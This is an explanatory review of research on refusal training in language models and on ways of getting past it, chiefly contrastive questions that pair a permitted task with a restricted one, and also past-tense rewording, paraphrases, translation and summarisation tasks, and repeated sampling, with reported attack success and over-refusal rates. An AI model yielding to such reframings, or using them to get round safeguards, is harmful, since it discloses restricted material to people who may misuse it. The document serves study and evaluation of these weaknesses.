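# Contrastive and comparative questions and the limits of refusal training in language models

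## What are refusal training and contrastive questions?

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies train these models further to make chat assistants. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the assistant to decline requests the company's policy forbids, such as a request for help with a crime. It works fairly well on requests that state a harmful aim openly, but it has worked less well on contrastive questions, which ask the model to compare or contrast two things, one permitted and one restricted. Some models that refuse a plain request have disclosed the same material when a user asked for it as one side of a comparison. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024. They gave harmful answers to at most 4% of plain requests and to between 26% and 86%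 of contrastive ones, depending on the model and the test set.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts from a written policy, such as OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI trains its models towards this document but acknowledges in it that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. Some such gap is hard to avoid, because a policy states general rules and training mostly supplies examples.

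The examples come first, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Trainers collect requests paired with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is likely to give those answers. To teach refusal, the trainers include forbidden requests, each paired with a polite refusal. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this with three small open models and published the results in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from a collection in which hired workers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, had GPT-3.5-turbo write a safe reply to each, checked the replies by hand and rephrased the questions as instructions. Then they added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without any refusals in its training data, one model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they reviewed. Adding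 500 to 1,000 refusals was enough to make the answers much less harmful, without visibly reducing general ability.

In the next stage, the model writes its own answers, which are then graded. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer refusals when requests break the policy, those refusals earn reward. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents the policy as a guide for the researchers and trainers who do this work.

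OpenAI used a variant of refusal training for its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the method. Trainers put the relevant policy text in front of each example request and told a model to consult it, decide whether to comply or refuse, and answer accordingly. They recorded the reasoning and the answer, discarded cases with unsafe answers, and trained on the rest with the policy text removed, so that the model had to recall the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly.

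Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a binary decision, in which the model complies in full if the prompt is safe and declines outright if it is unsafe. OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing was also binary, and told the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled a request for it. Yuan and colleagues call this approach brittle because it stresses when to refuse over what makes an output unsafe. They were arguing for a replacement, safe-completion, which grades the answer instead, so they had a reason to emphasize the flaw.

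Refusal training can't cover every harmful request, so the model has to generalise from whatever pattern its training examples share. That pattern can be narrow. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I do this?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to doing this") more often than models trained to refuse instructions, although the content was the same in both cases. When asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, even models without refusal training tended to give a safe reply, but they argued for the claim when told to. These were small models trained on little safety data. A larger commercial model with far more safety data may generalise better, though how much better would have to be tested.

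### Questions that ask for a comparison

People were asking search engines for comparisons long before chat models existed. Bondarenko, Braslavski and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Web Search Questions*, studied a year of questions submitted to the Russian search engine Yandex in 2012. They counted a question as comparative if it showed an intent to compare items, or groups of items, by their similarities or differences. Of 50,000 sampled questions, 2.8% were comparative, and over the whole log, Yandex received at least one such question per second on average. Of the comparative questions, 43% named the items to compare, and the rest left the set open, as in asking which tablet is best to buy. The share of comparative questions may well be different for chat assistants.

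A contrastive question is a comparative question in which one side of the comparison falls under a restriction. Many people have good reasons to ask about the dangerous or dishonest side. In the Yandex log, the question of how to tell honey fungi from deadly skullcaps rose to eighth place among comparative questions in September, when Russians go mushroom picking. People who take supplements need to know both the safe dose and the excessive one. *Vitamin A*, a nutrition reference chapter, recommends 900 micrograms a day for men and 700 for women, and puts the upper limit for adults at 3,000 micrograms of the preformed vitamin. It would also be hard to teach people to recognise fraudulent email without describing the fraud. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, does this by reproducing a real example and listing the signs of fraud, including the generic greeting and the link for updating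 payment details.

Teachers do much the same with mistakes. *Learning to Solve Trigonometry Problems That Involve Algebraic Transformation Skills* cites research in which students who saw correct and incorrect decimals side by side overcame misconceptions about the size of decimals. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* describes a solved subtraction problem with one mistake, which students have to follow step by step to find the error.

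Developers know that a useful assistant has to answer questions of this sort. In its 2024 document, OpenAI has the model refuse to help a would-be shoplifter but answer a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The company admits that advice on deterrence can also help a thief, and treats that as misuse by the person rather than misbehaviour by the model. A blanket ban on describing the bad side would be simple to train, but it would leave both the shop owner and the mushroom picker without the answers they need.

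### The school quiz

Suppose a school runs a study assistant that may teach anything in the course but must not reveal the answers to tonight's quiz. (OpenAI's 2024 document includes a similar example, a mathematics tutor told to give hints and withhold the full solution.) Question 4 is 1/2 + 1/3. The answer is 5/6, but many pupils will write 2/5 because they add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers.

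The assistant refuses when a pupil asks for the answer to question 4, as the school intends. If another pupil asks how to add fractions, it explains the method, perhaps with 1/4 + 1/5 as the example. A third pupil asks how the right answer to question 4 differs from the common wrong answer, 2/5, which is a sensible question that a good tutor would welcome. A full reply explains that 2/5 comes from adding the tops and bottoms, that halves and thirds must be turned into sixths before adding, and that 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. This reply breaks the assistant's rule because it includes the answer to question 4.

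The comparison has two sides, and by normal teaching standards, an answer that describes only one is poor. Describing the restricted item therefore becomes part of a permitted task. The student may not have asked for that description directly, or even meant to get it.

An assistant can give away the answer without stating it. If it says only that the right answer is larger than 2/5 by 13/30, the pupil can add the two to get 5/6, because the difference and one side of a comparison determine the other side. The assistant can keep the rule by explaining the same mistake on different fractions. For 1/4 + 1/5, the faulty method gives 2/9 and the correct one gives 9/20. The pupil learns what went wrong and still has to do question 4 alone, so the assistant can teach within the rule even though the rule forbids a complete answer to this particular question.

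The quiz is easier than real policies in one respect, because its restricted item is a single number and everyone can agree whether a reply contains it. Many real cases are dual-use requests, which have legitimate purposes but whose detailed answers could also help someone do harm. Yuan and colleagues name biology and cybersecurity as typical areas, where a general answer may be safe but a sufficiently detailed one may not be. Careful people can disagree about how much detail is safe.

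### Counting failures

The standard measure of the weakness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the model gives an answer judged harmful. In notation adapted from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i;\, P_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test requests, $P_i$ is a harmful request in its plain form, $R_i$ is the model's answer to the version of that request the testers sent, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer counts as a successful attack and 0 otherwise. If testers put 50 contrastive questions to the quiz assistant and 12 replies reveal an answer, the rate is 12/50, or 24%. The judge checks each reply against the plain request, not its rewording. This matters for contrastive questions because a reply can make a good comparison and still leak an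 answer.

The judge may be a person, a simple text search or another language model, known as a judge model. Text search is cheap and easy to fool. On one of their tests Bianchi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with "No" or "I am sorry"; by that standard, an apology followed by the full working of question 4 would pass as a refusal. A judge model reads the whole reply but makes errors of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge $J$ from an ideal verdict $s$, the one an expert would reach who applied the policy correctly. Testers want to know the rate under $s$ and can observe only the rate under $J$. If the true rate is $a$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the observed rate is

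$$ta + f(1-a).$$

If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will flag about 7% of answers overall. False alarms therefore distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, as a developer hopes it will be after a repair.

Sachdeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether answers were harmful. It rarely missed a harmful answer but sometimes flagged safe ones, so one of the three authors also read the answers, and they counted an attack as successful only when both the author and GPT-4 judged the answer harmful. The two agreed about 90% of the time. An author judging his or her own attack isn't neutral, but requiring both verdicts can't give a higher count than using either judge alone.

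Contrastive questions cause a further problem for judges because the answers tend to mix permitted and restricted material. Sachdeva and colleagues also tried to grade harmfulness from 1 to 5, but the scale performed badly, probably, they thought, because GPT-4 had difficulty scoring text that combined safe and unsafe parts. For two of the models, they ended up extracting the harmful parts by hand and scoring those. In the quiz example, a page of excellent teaching with 5/6 in its last line is mostly harmless by volume, so it could get a low score even though it gives the pupil the answer. A yes-or-no verdict avoids this problem but treats a vague hint and a complete solution alike.

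Rates from different studies also need to be compared carefully. Suppose a model leaks a given answer once in ten tries. Testers who try each request once will find a rate near 10%. Testers who try each request ten times and count any leak will find about 65%, if the tries are independent. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons mix different quantities in this way, and that the choice of test requests and of judge can also make comparisons misleading. A gap between plain and contrastive requests within one study, with the same model and judge, is more reliable than a ranking of models from different papers.

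A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that an assistant is good, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore need to measure over-refusal too, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal increased with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 refusals in its training data, their model treated more than half of 50 harmless test questions as potentially unsafe. The questions, such as one about where to shoot a photo, superficially resembled dangerous ones. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests of that kind.

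Over-refusal and disclosure could have the same cause, although they look like opposite faults and fixing one might seem likely to worsen the other. A model that has learned the surface features of forbidden requests will refuse the photographer and give the pupil 5/6, because the photographer's question has those features and the pupil's does not. A model that understands the restricted content would help the photographer and give the pupil other fractions. The evidence on contrastive questions therefore needs to show whether the model learned what is harmful or which requests look harmful.

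## What have tests of contrastive questions found?

Most of the evidence on contrastive questions comes from Sachdeva and colleagues, who presented their study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. They tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found a gap between plain and contrastive requests that is far too large to be due to chance. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on how many tries each request got, who wrote the questions and how the judges treated mixed answers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models released since then.

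### How the test worked

The researchers drew 50 harmful requests from each of three public collections. AdvBench has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation. MaliciousInstructions has 100 and comes from Bianchi and colleagues' work on refusal training. XSTest mainly measures over-refusal, using 250 safe questions, but the study drew only on its 200 unsafe questions, which a model should decline. The researchers sorted the 150 requests by hand into five categories of harm: illegal activity, fraud or deception, physical harm, hate or violence, and a small remainder for malware and privacy violations.

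Software then turned each request into a contrastive question that set a harmless task beside its harmful counterpart.

The ten models came in five pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model. Four pairs were open models, which anyone can download: Llama-2 (7B and 70B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) from Meta, Gemma-2 (9B and 27B) from Google, and Phi-3 (mini and medium) from Microsoft. The numbers in parentheses give each model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The fifth pair was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The results are most complete for GPT-4o and the smaller model of each open pair.

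Every model ran at a temperature of zero, meaning it always chose the most likely next word, so asking the same question again would normally produce the same answer. The open models also ran without a safety system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer can place before the conversation, so their headline figures reflect refusal training alone. A company building a product on one of these models could add such a prompt. When the researchers tried one on the same five models, the average success rate fell from 57% to about 34%.

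### What the models disclosed

Of the five models' 750 answers to plain requests, 10 were harmful, while 430 of the 750 contrastive questions (57%) drew a harmful answer. The table gives each model's attack success rate over all 150 requests. Its last column is an estimate, explained below, of what the rate would have been with only one try per request.

| Model | Plain request | Contrastive question | Contrastive, first try only (estimate) |
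|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 37% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 51% | 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 73% | 60% |

On average, the five models disclosed harmful material in answer to 60% of the contrastive questions based on AdvBench requests, 47% of those based on XSTest and 64% of those based on MaliciousInstructions. Every model's rate was well above its rate for plain requests on all three datasets. Llama-2-7B did best, but it still disclosed harmful material in answer to 26% of the XSTest questions, compared with none of the same requests in plain form.

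The study also tested several older methods of getting around refusals on the same requests. One of them, the fallacy failure attack, matched contrastive questions on GPT-4o, with both succeeding 73% of the time, but it failed every time on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. The older methods tended to work on some models and fail on others, whereas contrastive questions worked at least a third of the time on all five. The weakness that contrastive questions exploit is therefore probably not specific to one company's training.

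The main results can't show how much of the effect is due to the comparison itself, because the rewritten questions differed from the plain requests in other ways, such as being a different length and including a harmless task. Any of these differences might have made a refusal less likely.

Success rates varied widely by type of harm. Contrastive questions succeeded 72% of the time for fraud, 59% for illegal activity and 21% for physical harm. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 85% of the fraud questions and 30% of the physical harm ones. Every model had its lowest rate on physical harm except Llama-2-7B, which disclosed nothing in the remainder category. That category had only two requests, and hate and violence had ten, so neither result supports much of a conclusion. GPT-4o's reported rate of 100% in the remainder category represents two harmful answers.

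Part of the difference comes from the test questions, though developers may also have trained their models more thoroughly on physical harm. Sachdeva and colleagues checked each rewritten question and found that about 10% had drifted from the subject of the original request. In the school's case, a drifted question might ask how fractions differ from decimals. The study assistant could answer it in full without discussing question 4, and its score would improve even though the question hadn't tested its rule.

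The drift was worst in XSTest, where it affected 11 of the 50 questions (22%), mostly short requests about physical violence. The rewriting tended to turn these into something vague about preventing harm. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model had learned in safety training to avoid violent words. If all 11 were physical harm requests and none could have succeeded, the success rate on the other 16 physical harm requests would be about 36%, half the rate for fraud. Drift can therefore explain some of the difference between the categories, but probably not all of it.

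Drift also means that 57% could be an underestimate. If no drifted question succeeded, the rate on the remaining questions was about 64%.

The researchers wrote a set of contrastive questions by hand as a check. These scored about 12 points higher than the automatic ones on XSTest and 6 points higher on MaliciousInstructions, but 18 points lower on AdvBench, which fell from about 60% to about 42% and from second place to last. The differences cancel out, so the overall average would be much the same with either set, but the figure for a single collection depends much more on which set is used.

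The researchers found that the larger model in each family was more likely to disclose harmful material. The average increase was about 12 points on AdvBench, 8 on XSTest and 10 on MaliciousInstructions. The researchers attribute this to the larger models being better at reasoning and following instructions, but success rates alone can't confirm that explanation.

The comparison has only two sizes per family, and the models in one of the five pairs differ in much more than size. The tested versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o date from June 2023 and August 2024, and OpenAI has not published their parameter counts. In any single pair, a difference of 10 points on 50 requests could easily be chance, but an average increase of about 10 points over all the pairs and collections is less likely to be chance.

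The changes Meta made between two generations of Llama had about three times as much effect as moving from a small model to a large one. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are nearly the same size, but the newer one disclosed harmful material 30 points more often. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that a more capable model will handle contrastive questions better or worse, since training evidently makes a large difference.

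### How reliable is the 57%?

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 44%, but the body of the paper and the project page that Sachdeva and colleagues maintain give about 57%. The detailed results support 57%. The abstract's figure could be a gain over older methods, since it appears in a sentence that compares the new method with existing ones. The paper says there are five comparison methods but lists seven, including the plain request. Contrastive questions beat the average of the first five by 44 points and the average of all seven by 43, so the abstract's figure may be a difference that the researchers calculated before they added the last two.

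GCG needs access to a model's internals, so it couldn't run on GPT-4o, and this calculation counts the missing result as zero. The paper seems to do the same when it gives GCG an average of 22% and describes contrastive questions as more than twice as successful. On the four models where both methods ran, GCG averaged 28% and contrastive questions averaged 54%, a little less than double.

**Sample size.** The usual margin of error for a measured rate is

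$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the rate and $n$ is the number of requests. For a rate near 50% on 50 requests, this comes to about 14 percentage points either way. With all 150 requests it falls to 8. The study therefore can't tell us whether GPT-4o, at 73%, is really more vulnerable than Llama-3.1-8B, at 67%, but it does separate both from Llama-2-7B. The difference between fraud and physical harm also survives, although the second rests on only 27 requests. None of these margins matters much for the main result, because a gap of 56 points between plain and contrastive requests is several times larger than any of them.

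The formula assumes the requests are a random sample of a larger population. The researchers instead chose requests they considered representative, and 74% of the 150 were about illegal activity or fraud. The average would have been lower with more requests about physical harm.

**The second try.** When a model refused a contrastive question, the testers sent it a second version. Plain requests got only one try, so the comparison wasn't quite even. About 79% of the successes came with the first version, averaged over the models and collections. Applying the shares for each model and collection to the main results gives the last column of the table, whose average is 45%. The column is approximate, because the breakdown seems to rest on slightly different counts from the main results. Llama-3.1-8B depended most on the second version, which produced a third of its successes. For a fair comparison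 with plain requests, 45% is a better figure than 57%. (Its closeness to the abstract's 44% is probably a coincidence.)

One of the older methods in the study sends the plain request repeatedly, varying how randomly the model picks its words. It succeeded less than 2% of the time on average and never more than 6%. Many more tries may work better, however. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama-2-7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. None of their three judges found a success with one answer per request, but a judge model counted half of the requests as successful with 100 answers per request.

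That is close to the 46% that contrastive questions achieved with the same model on AdvBench in at most two tries. The two studies used different judges and perhaps different requests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking one answer out of many also makes it more likely that a judge's false alarm is counted as a success. Even so, the near-zero rates for plain requests apply to asking once. A determined person might extract some of the same material by asking many times, so the contrastive question may mainly save effort. It also makes accidental disclosure more likely, because an ordinary user might ask for a comparison but has no reason to repeat a refused request 100 times.

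The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that translates requests into languages with little training data. The method succeeded 96% of the time when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

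Counting an answer as harmful only when GPT-4 and an author agreed protects the contrastive results from this kind of error. The two agreed on 93% of the 750 answers to contrastive questions and disagreed on about 50. Even if GPT-4 had called all of those 50 harmful, relying on it alone would have raised the rate of harmful answers only from 57% to 64%. Agreement was only 70% for DeepInception, a method that wraps the request in layers of fiction, because its answers often strayed from the original request.

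Both studies tried two of the older methods, DeepInception and GCG, on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests, which allows a rough outside check. For DeepInception, Sachdeva and colleagues measured 28% and the other study's judge model gave 30%. For GCG, the figures were 28% and 18%. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 0% for DeepInception and 4% for GCG. Sachdeva and colleagues' results are thus close to those of one strict outside judge and far from those of another. Nobody outside the original team seems to have graded the answers to the contrastive questions.

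Answers that mix harmful and harmless text are hard to grade for harm. On the 1-to-5 harm scale, GPT-4o's answers to contrastive questions averaged about 1.5, which would suggest that they were nearly harmless, but the harmful passages that the researchers extracted by hand averaged about 4.0. The harmful passages from Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 4.4.

Refusals can't explain the low first score. If the 73% of GPT-4o's answers that counted as harmful had each scored 4 and the others 1, the average would have been about 3.2. The judge must have given low marks to many answers that contained seriously harmful passages, and the researchers' examples include unsafe answers that received a 1. A developer who monitored this model with an average harm score would have seen almost nothing wrong.

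The high scores also need some caution, because they come from 30 answers per model and cutting out a passage removes any warnings around it. The verdicts cover whether an answer broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy. They don't show whether the instructions would have worked, or whether they would have given a reader anything that an ordinary web search would not.

### Models released since 2024

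All of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and there appears to be no published test of the same questions on a model from 2025 or 2026. The only known later use is in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis that tests a defence on Llama-3.1-8B, which was already in the original study, so its results don't show whether the questions work on newer models. Before the defence was applied, contrastive questions succeeded 53% and 46% of the time in the high-threat settings of two collections of requests. These rates are lower than the original 67%, but they suggest that the weakness isn't confined to the first study's 150 requests.

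Tests of other attacks suggest it is risky to apply the 57% figure to current models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 recent models against a range of attacks, none of them known to be contrastive questions. Success rates for single-message attacks ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 65% for the weakest model. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the range is too wide for any single number to describe current models. A low rate in such a test also doesn't prove that a model is safe against contrastive questions, given that all five models in the original study refused nearly every plain request.

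The original study left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, an omission that now looks more serious. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) directly asked newer models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied, whereas Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. If models from different companies differ this much on explicit requests, results for Llama and GPT-4o are a poor guide to how Claude or Gemini would respond to comparative questions.

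The study also tested only single messages, although people who ask for comparisons often follow up. The researchers expected the method to be more effective in longer conversations. Cisco's results suggest that this would depend on the model. When the attack continued over several messages, success rates rose by more than 54 points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1, but decreased for all three Amazon models that Cisco tested.

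Anyone who repeats the study will need new questions. The three collections and the researchers' code are public, so a newer model could have learned to refuse these particular requests without learning anything about comparisons. Aithos Foundation's *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports that as models improve, their remaining failures often centre on the exact prompts that evaluators have published. It recommends testing with groups of questions that mean the same thing and keeping some of them private.

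## Do other changes of wording or task have the same effect?

Some do. GPT-4o gave harmful answers about as often when requests were put in the past tense as when they were turned into comparisons, though most plain paraphrases failed to get such answers. Several models that refuse to write harmful text will translate or summarise it if the user supplies it, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did worse on that test than GPT-4 Turbo. Some of these changes alter the user's request more than others, so a good model should not treat them all the same way.

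### When should two requests get the same treatment?

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose that a model that gives a safe answer to one request should give a safe answer to every request with the same meaning. They call this standard "strong structural safety generalisation".

To test a model against the standard, they pair each request in one set with exactly one request in another, such as English requests with their Welsh translations. Two requests count as equivalent if they meet two conditions. They must have the same core meaning, which testers can ensure by using a change that plainly preserves it, like translation, or check with software that measures similarity. They must also be equally harmful, so that a yes-or-no classification puts both on the same side. Write $S(x) = 1$ if the model's answer to request $x$ is safe,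 and $M(x)$ for the partner of $x$. The model passes if, for every pair,

$$S(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; S(M(x)) = 1,$$

and the same holds with the two requests exchanged.

The school's study assistant refuses to give the answer to question 4 when a pupil asks in English. Under this standard, it should also refuse when a pupil asks in Welsh or spreads the request over three messages. But the standard requires only consistency, so an assistant that refused everything would pass, and so would one that revealed every answer in every language, since it would have no safe responses to carry over. Testers therefore still need the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate.

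Broomfield and colleagues tested GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models released up to 2024 and found that splitting a request over several messages or putting it into pictures changed how safely the models answered. The tests with several messages also disguised the request with a simple cipher, so they don't show how much splitting matters without one. The team built a filter that rewrites requests in plain English because they thought refusal training works best on plain English.

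They deliberately left out changes that alter the meaning of a request. They count a change of tense as preserving the meaning, which is debatable.

### Changes of wording

Bianchi and colleagues found an early example of refusal failing to carry over from questions to instructions. The failure was only partial, because models trained on questions still scored fairly low for harm when given malicious instructions. A training set split evenly between questions and instructions did about as well as instructions alone. Bianchi and colleagues used only a few phrasings and caution that this limits their conclusions.

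A change of tense had a much larger effect on commercial models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one 20 times in the past tense. They counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 answers harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the results for six of their models. Its last column uses a second judge, Llama-3 70B, instructed to count only answers with specific harmful details.

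| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |

The 88% success rate for GPT-4o overstates the effect of the wording, because each request had 20 chances to succeed. With a single past-tense question per request, the rate was 57%, which is the fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests. Llama-3 8B had the lowest success rate, but it was the only one of the six models run with a system prompt urging it to be safe.

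The rewording changed more than the tense. Many of the original requests are instructions to write something, and the new versions are questions about what people have done. The future-tense versions presumably became questions too, and they reached 61% on GPT-4o, so much of the effect on that model may come from features that both rewordings share. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tense itself clearly mattered, because the past tense succeeded ten times as often as the future. (The paper prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably by mistake, which makes this comparison harder to check.)

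Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the difference may arise because the training data contains more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or because the models treat questions about history as more innocent. They didn't test either explanation directly, but they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse past-tense requests once they added examples to its training data, which suggests that such examples had been scarce.

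For most of the models, nearly every past-tense request about hacking, fraud or economic harm succeeded. Requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often, and the researchers think this is probably because they contain words that mark them as harmful. Contrastive questions also succeeded most often when they were about fraud. A request for help with fraud can use only ordinary business vocabulary, so a model that relied on alarming words would tend to miss it.

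Developers seem able to fix a known weakness without fixing others. GCG, an older method, adds a string of characters to the request. Strings found on another model succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. With the same judge, past-tense questions also succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

Refusal seems to carry over between languages better than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English also made models safer in other languages. They suggest that models represent a concept similarly across languages but have to represent past and present differently. This hypothesis probably has limits, since other researchers have obtained harmful answers by translating requests into languages with little training data. A strict judge gave one such method a very low success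 rate, but that doesn't show that the models refused, since they may have given useless answers instead.

### Paraphrases and related questions

Developers could train models against a specific change such as putting a request in the past tense. A broader worry is that models might disclose harmful material in answer to questions nobody designed to get around a refusal. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. For each request, software produced about 1,000 natural questions on the same subject. The baseline was about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request.

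For 82% of the requests, at least one related question drew a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with 41% for paraphrases. Each question was asked four times and counted only if at least three answers were harmful, so these results weren't due to randomness in GPT-4's word choice. Even so, each request was tried with about 1,000 questions, and one was enough for it to count as a success. The result for paraphrases is therefore partly good news, because for 59 of the 100 requests, none of the roughly 1,000 paraphrases succeeded.

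In a second experiment, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one related question for 89% of the requests, but on average only 36 of the 1,000 questions for each request succeeded, or about 4%. For paraphrases, the average was 22, or about 2%. Someone who asked GPT-4o hundreds of the related questions would therefore usually have got a harmful answer, even though any single question would usually have failed.

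The 4% doesn't measure how well GPT-4o recognised harm, because it includes many questions that may have had harmless answers. Under the researchers' definition of success, the judge assessed each answer alongside the new question instead of the original request, so an answer could count as harmful even if it dealt with something else. The tests of tense and comparison checked answers against the original request, which makes their successes easier to interpret.

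Addepalli and colleagues also measured how the success rate varied with similarity to the original question. They used software that converts each question to a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell as they required greater similarity, though it was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7. The fall fits the idea that refusal training protects best against questions similar to its own examples. But a stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions to try, so the rate would have fallen somewhat even if similarity made no difference.

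Comparing models gives better evidence. Mistral 7B, an older open model, gave harmful answers to 35% of the original requests, and the researchers suspect that its training had not covered them. On average, 357 of its 1,000 paraphrases succeeded, but only 95 of the 1,000 related questions did. With GPT-4o, related questions succeeded more often than paraphrases. It refused all the original requests, and still refused 97% of them when the researchers tried each one 100 times, perhaps because these public requests were in its training data. If they were, the training protected GPT-4o well on those requests, a little less well on paraphrases and less again on other questions about the same subject. Mistral 7B, without that protection, disclosed more when the question was more direct.

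### Changes of task

A user can also keep the harmful subject but change the task. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) put 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models in several forms. In one, the model had to choose the better of two replies to the request, a refusal and a harmful answer. In another, it had to say whether a given reply was safe. The school could test its assistant this way by showing it a reply that reveals 5/6 and asking whether a study assistant should have sent it.

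Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but they chose the wrong reply 4%, 6% and 21% of the time, respectively, and misjudged the safety of a reply 8%, 15% and 11% of the time. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of the plain requests but chose the wrong reply 66% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The model discloses nothing new when it makes these errors, since the harmful text is already in the question. Some of them aren't errors of judgement either. Llama-2-13B failed 32% of the choices, but almost half of those failures were refusals to do the exercise. Still, the results show that a model can be reliable at refusing a request but less reliable at telling a harmful reply from a harmless one. An assistant needs to be able to tell them apart to notice that its own comparison has become harmful.

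Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, found even larger differences between tasks. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B each refused all 50 harmful requests to write text. But GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of the harmful translation requests, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the classification requests, which ask the model to assign a text to a category.

Two features of the test exaggerate the contrast. Each task used different requests, partly from different sources, so a gap between tasks may reflect the requests rather than the task. The judge also recorded only whether the model answered or refused, so the test would count helping a content moderator classify a hateful remark as a successful attack, even though the moderator has a good reason to ask. Differences between models on the same task are easier to trust, and they were large. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for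 example, answered only 14% of the translation requests.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test that included more recent models. They combined each of 1,357 harmful texts with each of nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining the text, which gave 12,213 answers per model. On average, 36% of GPT-5.2's answers were harmful, compared with 39% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44% for Qwen3, an open model. The rate was 22% for GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than GPT-5.2, and lowest for Llama 3, at 4%.

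Across the nine models, translation led to harmful answers most often, at 51% of the time, followed by summarising at 40%. The rate was only 7% when the task was to write something new on the topic of the user's text. Most harmful answers closely followed that text.

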